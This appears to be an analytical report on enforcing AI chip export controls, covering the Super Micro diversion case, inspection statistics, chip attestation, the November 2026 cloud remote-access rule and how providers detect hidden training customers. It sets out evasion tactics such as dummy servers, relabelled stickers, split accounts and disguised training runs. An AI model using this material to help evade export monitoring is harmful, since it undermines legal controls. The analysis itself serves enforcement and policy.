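A buyer's power supply is harder to fake than its address. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 500 of them need up to about 5 megawatts, plus power for cooling. That requires a large grid connection, transformers and a contract with an electricity company, all of which the seller can ask to see. A letter from the buyer is much weaker evidence, because anyone willing to forge an end-user statement can forge a letter too.

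The guidance doesn't cover where a buyer's money comes from. It supplements an older general list in the export regulations, which does include a customer who offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance. In the Houston case, the source of the money was revealing. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney describing Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets. Hsu paid for the chips with more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and individuals tied to China, including a logistics company in Hong Kong.

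The supplier may have seen only a payment from an American customer. It could still have asked for the customer's financial statements, and a company with no assets would have struggled to explain how it could pay. Hsu's bank could see where the money came from. Either the supplier or the bank might have recognised the scheme if it had had the other's information.

A signed statement from the buyer does little to prevent this. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, then exported them. Such statements are more useful later to prosecutors, who have to prove that a defendant knew the rules.

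### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia chips. Its compliance staff placed holds on suspicious shipments and audited the customer, and a federal officer later inspected the goods. Prosecutors say the scheme continued despite these checks because people inside the company were running it.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises an indictment that a New York court unsealed on 19 March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager at the company in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three men deceived it. The account below is alleged, except for the conduct to which Sun has pleaded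 guilty.

Liaw and Chang allegedly arranged for a South-East Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped many of them from the United States, where they were assembled, to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, whose logistics contractor repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The $510 million covers only that period, though some news reports give it as the total diverted.

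The timing fits messages that Gerut (2026) quotes in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*. In January 2025 the US government announced export restrictions that were due to start in May. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" BIS rescinded the rule and issued its red-flag guidance on May 13.

Super Micro noticed the customer's growth. Company-1 was already its eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, with $99.7 million in sales, and its orders kept rising. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the compliance team placed holds on shipments and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. The compliance team had evidently asked whether the customer could house the servers, and Chang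 and Company-1 allegedly produced false leases to suggest that it had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

Three inspections followed, and prosecutors describe how the defendants got through each one:

- Late 2024: Super Micro began an audit of Company-1. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from the company's own staff to carry it out.
- August 2025: The company planned a stricter audit. Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers, which were non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun estimated that the job would take about 100 people, with forklift operators, catering and a shuttle bus. The audit recorded 2,107 units in three warehouses, while a Super Micro compliance worker was off site enjoying entertainment at Company-1's expense.
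- December 2025: BIS sent an officer to verify the goods. Beforehand, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to dummies. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions under the name "Michael", pretending to work for Company-1's law firm.

Sun is the only defendant who has admitted guilt. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November 2026, requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask.

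Sun has admitted conspiring to divert the servers and to obstruct justice. His plea doesn't prove the rest of the indictment, such as the $2.5 billion total or the allegations against Liaw. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains a fugitive. Tom's Hardware reports that Company-1 was a Thai corporation and that the servers went on to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

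If the allegations are true, the exporter's questions would have had mixed success. The jump in orders did arouse suspicion. An ownership search might have found nothing wrong, since a South-East Asian company can knowingly act for Chinese buyers without being owned by them. Asking about money might have helped, because a customer that spent $99.7 million in one financial year needed to explain how it could afford $2.5 billion over two calendar years.

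The question about power looks like the best missed opportunity. If the 2,107 units had been eight-chip H100 servers, they would have needed about 21 megawatts before cooling, twice the level at which BIS advises extra scrutiny. The auditors found them in warehouses. A genuine customer may store servers for a few weeks while a building is finished, but has reason not to store them for longer, because new chips lose value every month. An auditor could have asked to see the data centre described in the leases and asked which servers were already running there.

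Super Micro had also looked for export violations before. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026) describes a 2024 board inquiry that reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to evade the rules. The company had pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting goods to Iran through a distributor in Dubai.

A Taiwanese case raises a similar concern about insiders. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted a group that includes staff of both Nvidia and Super Micro, according to *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight defendants, but most later reports give nine. The defendants allegedly got 74 servers into China and were trying to send another 56 when Taiwan's Coast Guard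 seized those servers in May.

NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* reports that prosecutors call an Nvidia manager the "core figure" of the network and have charged him with forgery and breach of trust. Nvidia says its investigation found no indication that he knew of the diversion. No court has decided the case yet. If the prosecutors are right, an Nvidia employee helped get the orders through, so a chip maker can't rely on its sales staff to vouch for a customer.

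### What an inspection has to test

The August audit covered more than 2,000 units but, according to prosecutors, failed to expose the fakes. A larger audit of the same kind would have failed too, because counting boxes and reading labels doesn't show whether the units are genuine.

If a share *f* of the units are fakes and each check detects a fake with probability *d*, an inspector who checks *n* units at random has a chance of about (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ of missing every fake. For example, if 10% of the units are fakes and the test always detects them, an inspector who checks 20 units has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of finding none.

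| Inspection | Fakes in the group sampled | Chance that a check spots a fake | Units checked | Chance of missing every fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, reliable test | 10% | 100% | 20 | 12% |
| Larger random sample, reliable test | 10% | 100% | 44 | 1% |
| Random sample, test that spots half of fakes | 10% | 50% | 20 | 36% |
| Reading the label on every unit | 10% | 0% | 2,107 | 100% |
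| Sample chosen by the company under inspection | 0% | 100% | 20 | 100% |

The last row applies when a cheat still has enough real servers to fill the sample. If 10% of 2,107 units are fakes, almost 1,900 are real, and a warehouse manager who chooses the 20 units can easily avoid the fakes. Checking 200 wouldn't help, because the manager could supply 200 real ones. The 12% figure holds only if every unit has the same chance of selection, which a salesman with a stake in the next order can prevent as easily as the customer can.

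In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe thousands of dummy units. If nearly all the units in the warehouses were replicas, an auditor who picked one or two and switched them on would very probably have exposed the scheme. Random sampling matters more against a careful smuggler who diverts only a tenth of the stock. The same arithmetic applies to paperwork. If one export transaction in ten were illegal, a random review of 11 would find none of the illegal ones 31% of the time, even if the reviewers recognised every one they saw.

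The inspector should also pick the serial numbers to check at random from the factory's shipping records, then ask to see those machines. If Super Micro had shipped 3,000 servers and 1,000 were missing, an inspector who sampled only the 2,000 still in the warehouse would find nothing wrong. A customer with several warehouses might move the same servers from one to the next between visits, so inspectors need to visit all the sites at once or seal each machine after checking it.

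The right sticker on a box proves little, because someone can loosen it with a hair dryer and move it to another box. A better test is to check the chip's identity cryptographically. At the factory, the maker stores a secret key inside the chip and records a matching public key with the serial number. The inspector switches the server on and sends each chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the maker's record. A replica can't produce the signature, and a recording of an earlier answer fails because the number is new each time. Nvidia has built such keys into its data-centre chips since the H100, as part of a security feature that lets customers confirm their hardware is genuine.

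A smuggler might answer the challenge by connecting a dummy to a real server in China, which would sign the number and send the signature back. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the machine from every network and communicating with it through the inspector's own equipment. Timing the reply can also help, because relaying the number to a distant server adds delay. Location verification uses the same principle to check a chip's distance from a known place.

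Testing servers takes longer than counting boxes because someone has to unpack each one and supply about 10 kilowatts to run it, and a warehouse may have no suitable outlet. Inspectors could bring their own power supply and test the machines one at a time, or insist that the customer move the sample to a data centre while they watch. A few days would be little time to spend checking $510 million worth of servers. If the customer refuses, the exporter has a reason to hold the next order.

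Even a perfect inspection shows only where the servers are on that day, and the customer can move them the next. The August 2025 audit came about three months after the alleged rush to ship servers to China, too late to stop those shipments, but it could have stopped further sales. Prosecutors say that Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly, and that Liaw was placing new orders within days.

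## Detecting hidden customers for rented training compute

An inspector can confirm that every server is genuine, installed and running without learning who is using it. A cloud provider can lawfully buy chips, keep them in the declared building for years, and rent them to a company that could not have bought them itself. The customer uploads code and data over the internet and downloads the finished model, so there is no shipment for customs to inspect.

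For several years US rules appeared to let Chinese companies rent advanced chips overseas. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule didn't expressly address whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres in South-East Asia grew to meet Chinese demand. In a November 2026 letter, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips overseas, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

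### The November 2026 rule

BIS addressed the gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule's new section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the US measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. Restricted companies include Chinese firms and their foreign subsidiaries.

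An operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer over several buildings, because the rule adds up access across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. The law firm finds it unclear whether an operator must also add together the access of separate restricted customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre, the operator is over the limit only if their access is combined.

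The rule also covers service through intermediaries. For example, a data centre might rent to a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. If the exporter knows this, the access counts as access for the Chinese company.

Servers that arrived lawfully can need a licence later. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if nobody moves a machine, and whoever holds the equipment must get the licence. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn recipients of this, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). WilmerHale found no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. But chips in the United States have never been exported, so the rule's text doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents a cluster in Virginia.

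Under export law, a seller "knows" of a prohibited use if it is aware that one is highly probable. To show that it lacked this knowledge, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, which must cover whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. A data centre operator that keeps its customers secret can therefore lose its supply of new chips. This threat is weaker against an operator that already has enough chips, but such an operator still breaks the rule if it serves restricted companies above the limit without a licence.

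The licence requirement doesn't apply to access that customers use only for "commercial recommender systems", the tools that rank products or videos for shoppers and social-media users. The supplier still has to report the arrangement to BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put the deadline at 17 February 2027 and note that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect that anything over 12 million TPP would qualify. BIS will consider applications case by case. The same rule introduces country-based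 licences for five destinations, which apply regardless of who rents the chips.

BIS also maintains that part of the restriction is not new. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes its view that the 2023 wording always covered a restricted company that was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the centre's computing. BIS tells companies that broke the 2023 rule under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily, which will surprise operators who relied on its earlier advice.

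It is uncertain whether BIS has the authority to regulate rentals at all. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. A data centre that challenged the rule could cite both the bill and the old advice.

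### How much training fits under the limit

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. A restricted company can therefore use up to 757 H100s without exceeding the 12 million TPP limit and triggering the licence requirement. That is about 95 eight-chip servers, which draw a little under a megawatt before cooling. A tenant could exceed the new limit with about a tenth of a 10-megawatt site, the size at which BIS's earlier guidance advises extra scrutiny.

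Newer chips reach the limit sooner. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips exceed it, or 223 of its B300s.

The limit applies to how much computing a customer can use at once, so the size of the model it can train depends on how long it keeps the chips. Together, 757 H100s have a peak speed of about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at 16 bits. At 40% of that peak, over the 7.8 million seconds in ninety days, they perform:

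7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The 90-day run would supply roughly a ninth of that. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Run at the limit | Operations | Share of GPT-4 estimate |
|---|---|---|
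| 90 days, 40% of peak, 16-bit numbers | 2.3 × 10^24 | 11% |
| Same, at 30% of peak | 1.7 × 10^24 | 8% |
| Same as the first row, with 8-bit numbers | 4.7 × 10^24 | 22% |
| Same as the first row, for a year | 9.5 × 10^24 | 45% |
| Same as the first row, at nine unlinked providers | 2.1 × 10^25 | 100% |

Efficiency makes little difference. Time and the number of providers matter much more, and the rule limits neither. The 8-bit row is optimistic because chips rarely get the full benefit of shorter numbers in training, though developers do train with 8-bit numbers.

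A single cluster at the limit is too slow to train a model on the scale of the largest current ones, because it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. But much useful training takes far less compute. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A tenant with 757 H100s would accumulate that many chip-hours in about five months. The 2.8 million figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments. Still, a restricted company could train such a model on rented chips without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. It could also adapt existing models or distil American ones.

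### What the provider can see

A provider that knows its customer is restricted has the fairly simple job of adding up the chips, because the rule counts training and inference alike. How the customer uses the chips matters when the provider doubts the customer's identity or stated purpose. For example, a social-media company may say that its cluster only recommends videos, or a small Singaporean firm may say that it is running a chatbot for local shops.

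The provider can look into these claims without opening the customer's files. It knows how many chips the customer reserved because it bills for them, and it also runs the network and pays for the electricity.

| Signal | What a large training run usually looks like | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved | Hundreds on one fast network, starting and stopping together | Serving one very large model, or a scientific simulation |
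| Duration | Weeks or months with few breaks | An annual contract for ordinary capacity |
| Power draw | High day and night, rising and falling together across servers | Inference on a large backlog of documents |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, regular exchanges among all of them | Inference with a model spread over several servers |
| Traffic leaving the site | Very little, then an occasional huge file | Backups |

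In simple cases, network traffic shows the clearest difference between training a model and running a chatbot. Suppose a customer is training a model with 100 billion parameters on several groups of servers, each holding a full copy. After every step, which may take only seconds, the groups have to combine their adjustments to each parameter. At two bytes per adjustment, that is 200 gigabytes of data, and with common methods each group sends about twice as much. A chatbot on the same 757 chips might produce 2,000 tokens per chip each second, but at about four bytes a token this is only 6 megabytes a second, and it goes out to users rather than to other servers.

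Power use may also help distinguish training from inference. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how the chips in a large training run compute at the same time, then wait while they exchange results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with each step. Demand for a chatbot tends to follow its users' day instead. The engineers wanted to protect the electricity grid from these swings, and their remedies include giving the chips extra work during the pauses and smoothing the power draw in hardware. An honest operator that adopts these remedies will also erase much of the signal. The paper's measurements don't show how often a provider would mistake inference for training.

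Several common workloads don't fit either pattern. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Writing the answers can take most of the computing, so the job spends much of its time on inference and updates the model's parameters in between. A company that generates training data with an existing model runs inference at full power all night and sends nothing to the public. A large recommender system also has to be trained, often on many chips at once, so a provider can't confirm from power and traffic alone that a customer qualifies for the exemption.

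A customer that knows what the provider measures can also disguise a training run. It could pause training at night to imitate the daily pattern of chatbot use, or send meaningless traffic to outside addresses. Both waste rented time. Training only 16 hours a day makes a run take 50% longer, which is expensive but tolerable for a customer that can't get chips any other way.

These signals therefore work best as a check on what the customer has said. If a customer says its cluster answers shoppers' questions, the outgoing traffic should include replies to shoppers. If 700 chips instead run at full power for six weeks and almost nothing leaves the building until a 2-terabyte file goes to an address in another country, the provider has good reason to ask what the file is and who is receiving it. A customer that expects the question can make the transfer harder to notice by sending the file in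 pieces or collecting it on a drive.

A provider can learn more about who the customer is from its finances and ownership. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 757 H100s cost about $3.3 million for 90 days. A company with two employees and no sales should be able to explain where that money comes from, and payment by an unrelated firm is a reason to ask who will get the model. In the Houston smuggling case, companies tied to China paid for a shell company's chips by wire transfer. A provider can ask for the same sort of financial evidence before it opens a large account.

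Ownership records can mislead, because a company can control a customer without holding its shares. It might lend the customer money, supply its engineers, or have a contract that gives it everything the customer produces. The rule therefore covers indirect control as well as ownership. To detect indirect control, the provider has to see loan agreements and contracts, which no public register will show. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule extends beyond the direct customer to the parties behind it. The provider therefore has to find out whom its customer is working for, and may need to change its contracts to get the right to ask.

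### Split accounts

A restricted company can also split its work across several accounts. Suppose it wants 1,500 H100s and opens five accounts with one provider, each for 300 chips and in the name of a different company. No single account would exceed the limit.

If the five companies are working on one training run, the provider has a good chance of connecting their accounts, because the accounts have to exchange data constantly. Separate cloud customers rarely send each other hundreds of gigabytes every few seconds. The accounts may also share a payer, an administrator, a software image or a storage folder, and their jobs will tend to start and stop together. If the companies have the same ultimate parent, the provider should discover this in the ownership check, before any of them runs a job.

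Traffic between the accounts disappears if they do separate jobs. One account could train the main model while others prepare data or test smaller versions, with staff carrying results between them. The provider then depends on payment and ownership records to link the accounts, and five front companies with different local owners could pass for five separate customers.

A customer who splits a training run across several providers is harder to detect, because each provider sees only its own part. Limited bandwidth used to be a serious obstacle to this, since ordinary training needs far more than the links between companies' data centres usually offer. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, needs less bandwidth because each group of machines trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates with the others. In their tests on small models, this cut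 communication by a factor of 500. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents.

Prime Intellect's run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly a fortieth of what one cluster at the limit could perform in 90 days. It showed that the method works over ordinary distances, but not that a company could train a model of GPT-4's size across nine providers. Connecting the nine sites might also make them "linked data centers", though the rule seems intended to cover a single operator's pooled capacity. Each operator might not know about the other eight.

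Chip makers and regulators are better placed than a single data centre to spot a customer that rents from several, because they deal with many operators. If nine operators all named the same Chinese parent in their customer checks, BIS could notice once it had the records in a form it could compare. The rule requires sellers to collect this information and be able to produce it, but it doesn't create a shared register of tenants. A company that used a different front at each provider would probably go undetected even if BIS compared the records.

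### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how long questions about ownership can stay open. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, relays a New York Times investigation from October 2025. The investigation reported that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a state-backed Chinese company that makes games and sells cloud computing, and then committed to buying about $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

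Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) reports that Senator Tom Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of a state-owned company and asked the Commerce Department to investigate its ownership. A state-backed company isn't necessarily state-owned, and Megaspeed's origins in a Chinese company don't establish who owns it now. If its ultimate parent was in China when it ordered the chips, the sellers needed licences regardless of who used them. Otherwise, the question is what Megaspeed did with the chips.

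The US government was already investigating Megaspeed, according to a joint statement the Commerce and Justice departments published on 17 November 2026, which is quoted at length in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Commerce opened the case in 2024, after its monitoring picked up signs of possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

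The statement announced no charges, according to Business Today. Commerce has since blacklisted Megaspeed and its subsidiary Speedmatrix, according to Business Today's *US moves to blacklist Singapore AI firm at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Blacklisting is an administrative decision and does not prove a crime. Megaspeed says that Huang left in August 2025 and that it is investigating its own operations. Infobae's *Estados Unidos oficializa la investigación contra Megaspeed* (2026) mentions allegations linking Huang to Chinese intelligence, which Reuters could not verify and China denies. Even if true, these allegations would not show who owned the company or used its chips.

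Alibaba was reportedly one of Megaspeed's largest customers. Renting to a Chinese company appeared to be lawful at the time, so this would not be evidence of smuggling. Officials also reportedly found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian site tied to Megaspeed. That is harder to explain for a company that makes its money by renting chips out, although a data centre under construction would also have boxed chips.

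The new rule would have applied to Megaspeed's customers at a much lower level of use. At $40,000 per processor, $2 billion would buy 50,000 processors. Under BIS's reading of the older rule, a Chinese tenant could use almost half of these before it became the primary user. Under section 744.24, the limit is 757 if the processors are H100s, or about 1.5% of the total. Nvidia would have had to ask Megaspeed about its customers before shipping and treat a refusal to answer as a reason not to ship. Working from California, Nvidia would still have struggled to detect a false answer.

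### Privacy and cost

The Commerce Department proposed customer checks for American cloud providers in 2024, and the objections to them apply in part to the new rule. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, supported the aim of preventing malicious use. But it warned in *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy* that providers would have to demand identity documents from Americans to show that they weren't foreign. For foreign customers, providers would have to store names, addresses, payment details and a record of every log-in, and give the data to the department on demand. CDT argued that some of these disclosures would break the Stored Communications Act, which bars providers from revealing such details without a subpoena or similar legal process, and that the record-keeping might conflict with European data-protection law.

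The 2026 rule is narrower because it concerns companies' ownership and how much computing they use. A provider can count chips and check a corporate parent without reading prompts. Under the rule, providers are expected to check for "any" customers under restricted ownership, and customers could evade a size cut-off by splitting their accounts. But someone who rents one eight-chip server has about a ninety-fifth of the capacity that triggers the rule, which is a reason to reserve detailed checks for large customers. A sensible compromise would be to ask every business for its ultimate parent and payer, add up the accounts that share either, and ask for contracts and funding details only when the total is large. Logs of individual users' activity add little to this, so a provider has no good reason to keep them for years.

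Data centres also have a commercial objection, because their chip supplier may now learn who their customers are, and some suppliers sell computing themselves. An independent auditor could inspect the records and give the supplier only the result. BIS hasn't said whether that would count as "sufficient information".

Checking customers costs money, mostly for lawyers' time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect data centres to renegotiate contracts, measure each customer's TPP across linked sites and document how they did it. For a customer at the limit, a $20,000 investigation would cost 0.6% of the $3.3 million rental in the example above. The proportion is much higher for a small provider with hundreds of small customers, which is another reason to check larger accounts more thoroughly than smaller ones.

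Lost business may cost more than the checks themselves. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, told BIS that overlapping regulations would probably undermine American leadership and hamper American firms abroad. In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advised against restricting American cloud services to Chinese customers. It argued that the October 2023 rule had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad. It also thought that few Chinese companies would want American cloud access while the gap in computing performance between China and the rest of the world remained relatively small.

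That second argument looks weaker now if the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance are right. But CSET's comment concerned American providers, and much of the later growth was in South-East Asian data centres, some run by companies like Megaspeed. Restrictions on American clouds alone would not have covered those. The 2026 rule applies to whoever operates the chips, so a foreign provider that uses Nvidia hardware would have to break the rule to win customers by asking fewer questions. It could still buy chips made outside American control, and the rule would then give neither BIS nor the seller any say over its tenants.

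## Judging an alert and choosing a response

Every detector described so far will sometimes flag a legitimate transfer, whether it monitors network traffic, shipping papers or a tenant's power use. The probability that a flagged transfer is harmful depends on the base rate (the share of all transfers that are harmful), the share of harmful transfers that the detector catches, and its false-alarm rate (the share of legitimate transfers that it flags).

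Suppose 1 transfer in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful transfers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million transfers, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate transfers, which is 9,999. The security team therefore gets 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are right, so any given alert has about a 0.9% chance of being right. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alerts and the same 90 real ones, and the chance would rise to 47%.

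| Harmful transfers | Chance an alert is right, 1% false alarms | Chance an alert is right, 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0009% | 0.09% |

Catching more of the harmful transfers barely changes these figures. A detector that caught all of them instead of 90% would raise the 0.9% only to 1%. The rates also have to use the same unit. For example, the 1% limit for the October 2026 inference monitor covers a whole period of monitoring, which is much stricter than 1% per transfer.

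Nobody knows how often a transfer of model weights is a theft, and a company would find it hard to measure its own rate. If it investigated 1,000 randomly chosen transfers and found nothing wrong, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are harmful. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, it would have to investigate about 30,000 and still find nothing wrong.

A second signal is usually easier to get. An alert with a 0.9% chance of being right has odds of about 1 to 111. Suppose the team then finds that someone created a new credential an hour before the transfer, which is 20 times as common in thefts as in false alarms. The odds become 20 to 111, a probability of about 15%. The comparison has to be with false alarms because a second signal adds little evidence if it has the same innocent explanation as the first. For example, an engineer who moves a backup to a new site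 may well create a credential and send an unusual amount of data.

### Comparing the costs

An alert that is probably wrong can still justify action if missing a real theft would cost far more than checking a false alarm. The amounts in this example are invented to show the method. A harmful transfer that goes through costs $1 billion, and blocking a legitimate one costs $1 million. A hold costs $20,000, and the review catches 95% of harmful transfers and clears every legitimate one. If *p* is the chance that the alert is right, the expected costs are:

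- Release: *p* × $1 billion
- Block: (1 − *p*) × $1 million
- Hold: $20,000 + *p* × 5% × $1 billion

| Response | Alert 0.9% likely to be right | Alert 47% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Release | $8.9 million | $474 million |
| Hold | $0.47 million | $23.7 million |
| Block | $0.99 million | $0.53 million |

Holding the transfer is cheapest for the weak alert, and blocking it is cheapest for the strong one. The review during a hold misses 1 harmful transfer in 20, and these misses become very expensive once many of the alerts are right. Blocking becomes cheaper than holding when the chance that the transfer is harmful reaches about 1.9%. Releasing is cheapest only when that chance is below about 0.002%, or 1 in 47,500. For an alert from the detector with 1% false alarms, the chance falls below that level if only 1 transfer in 10 million is harmful.

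These results assume that reviewers remain accurate even with about 10,000 alerts from the weaker detector per million transfers. If tired reviewers caught fewer than about 89% of harmful transfers, blocking would be cheaper even for the weaker detector's alerts. A better detector helps more than a better choice of response. Holding all the weaker detector's alerts costs about $4.7 billion per million transfers, mostly because reviewers miss some harmful ones, while blocking all the better detector's alerts costs about $0.1 billion. In both cases, the ten thefts that set off no alert cost another $10 billion.

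The answer also depends on whose losses count. A seller whose chips reach a prohibited buyer has already collected the money, and other people suffer most of the harm. Fortune (2026) describes a Texas lawsuit in which Ukrainian citizens seek money from American chip companies for injuries caused by Russian missiles and drones containing the companies' components. The companies argue that they didn't make the sales. If such suits fail, penalties are the main way to make a seller pay for the harm.

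*Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide for companies that sell or host these chips, cites a $95 million administrative penalty against an American supplier of chip-design software in July 2025. If a seller expects a penalty of that size and a 10% chance of getting caught, its own expected loss from a harmful sale is $9.5 million. With the other figures unchanged, it would prefer blocking to holding only if the alert was at least about 66% likely to be right. That threshold would be 1.9% if the seller counted the full $1 billion.

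### When the loss is uncertain or the thief adapts

The $1 billion loss is the hardest of these figures to estimate, but a rough estimate may be enough. For an alert with a 0.9% chance of being right, holding is cheapest for any loss between about $2.4 million and $2.2 billion. A rough estimate can lead to the wrong choice if it ignores a small chance of a much larger loss. Suppose a company thinks a theft would probably cost $100 million but has a 10% chance of costing $10 billion. The average loss is $1.09 billion, so the company should hold. If the chance of the larger loss is 25%, the average is about $2.6 billion and the company should block. A team that planned only for the most likely loss would hold in both cases.

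Governments also change their view of how harmful a transfer is. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in Houston against a ring accused of trying to smuggle H100 and H200 chips, around 7,000 of them according to The Wire China. Hours later, President Trump said he would let Nvidia ship H200s to vetted customers in China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). A diverted H200 probably does less extra harm if its buyer could have got a licence. But a smuggled chip may still go to a military laboratory that couldn't get one, and prosecutors maintain that the defendants needed licences at the time, regardless of any later change in policy.

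A thief who knows how the detector works can avoid setting it off. If the detector flags transfers over 50 gigabytes, the thief can send a 2-terabyte file in 41 parts of 49 gigabytes or less. The company should therefore add up everything an account has sent, over weeks if necessary. If such evasion cut the detector's catch rate from 90% to 30%, holding the transfer would still be the cheapest response to each alert, but 70 harmful transfers in every million would set off no alert. The company would then need a different detector, because changing its response to alerts would not stop those transfers.

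A thief may instead learn how to pass the review. The false leases and dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly served this purpose. A review that asks for the same documents every time will catch fewer harmful transfers as customers learn what to prepare. If it caught only half of them, holding would cost about $4.5 million per alert, while blocking would still cost $0.99 million.

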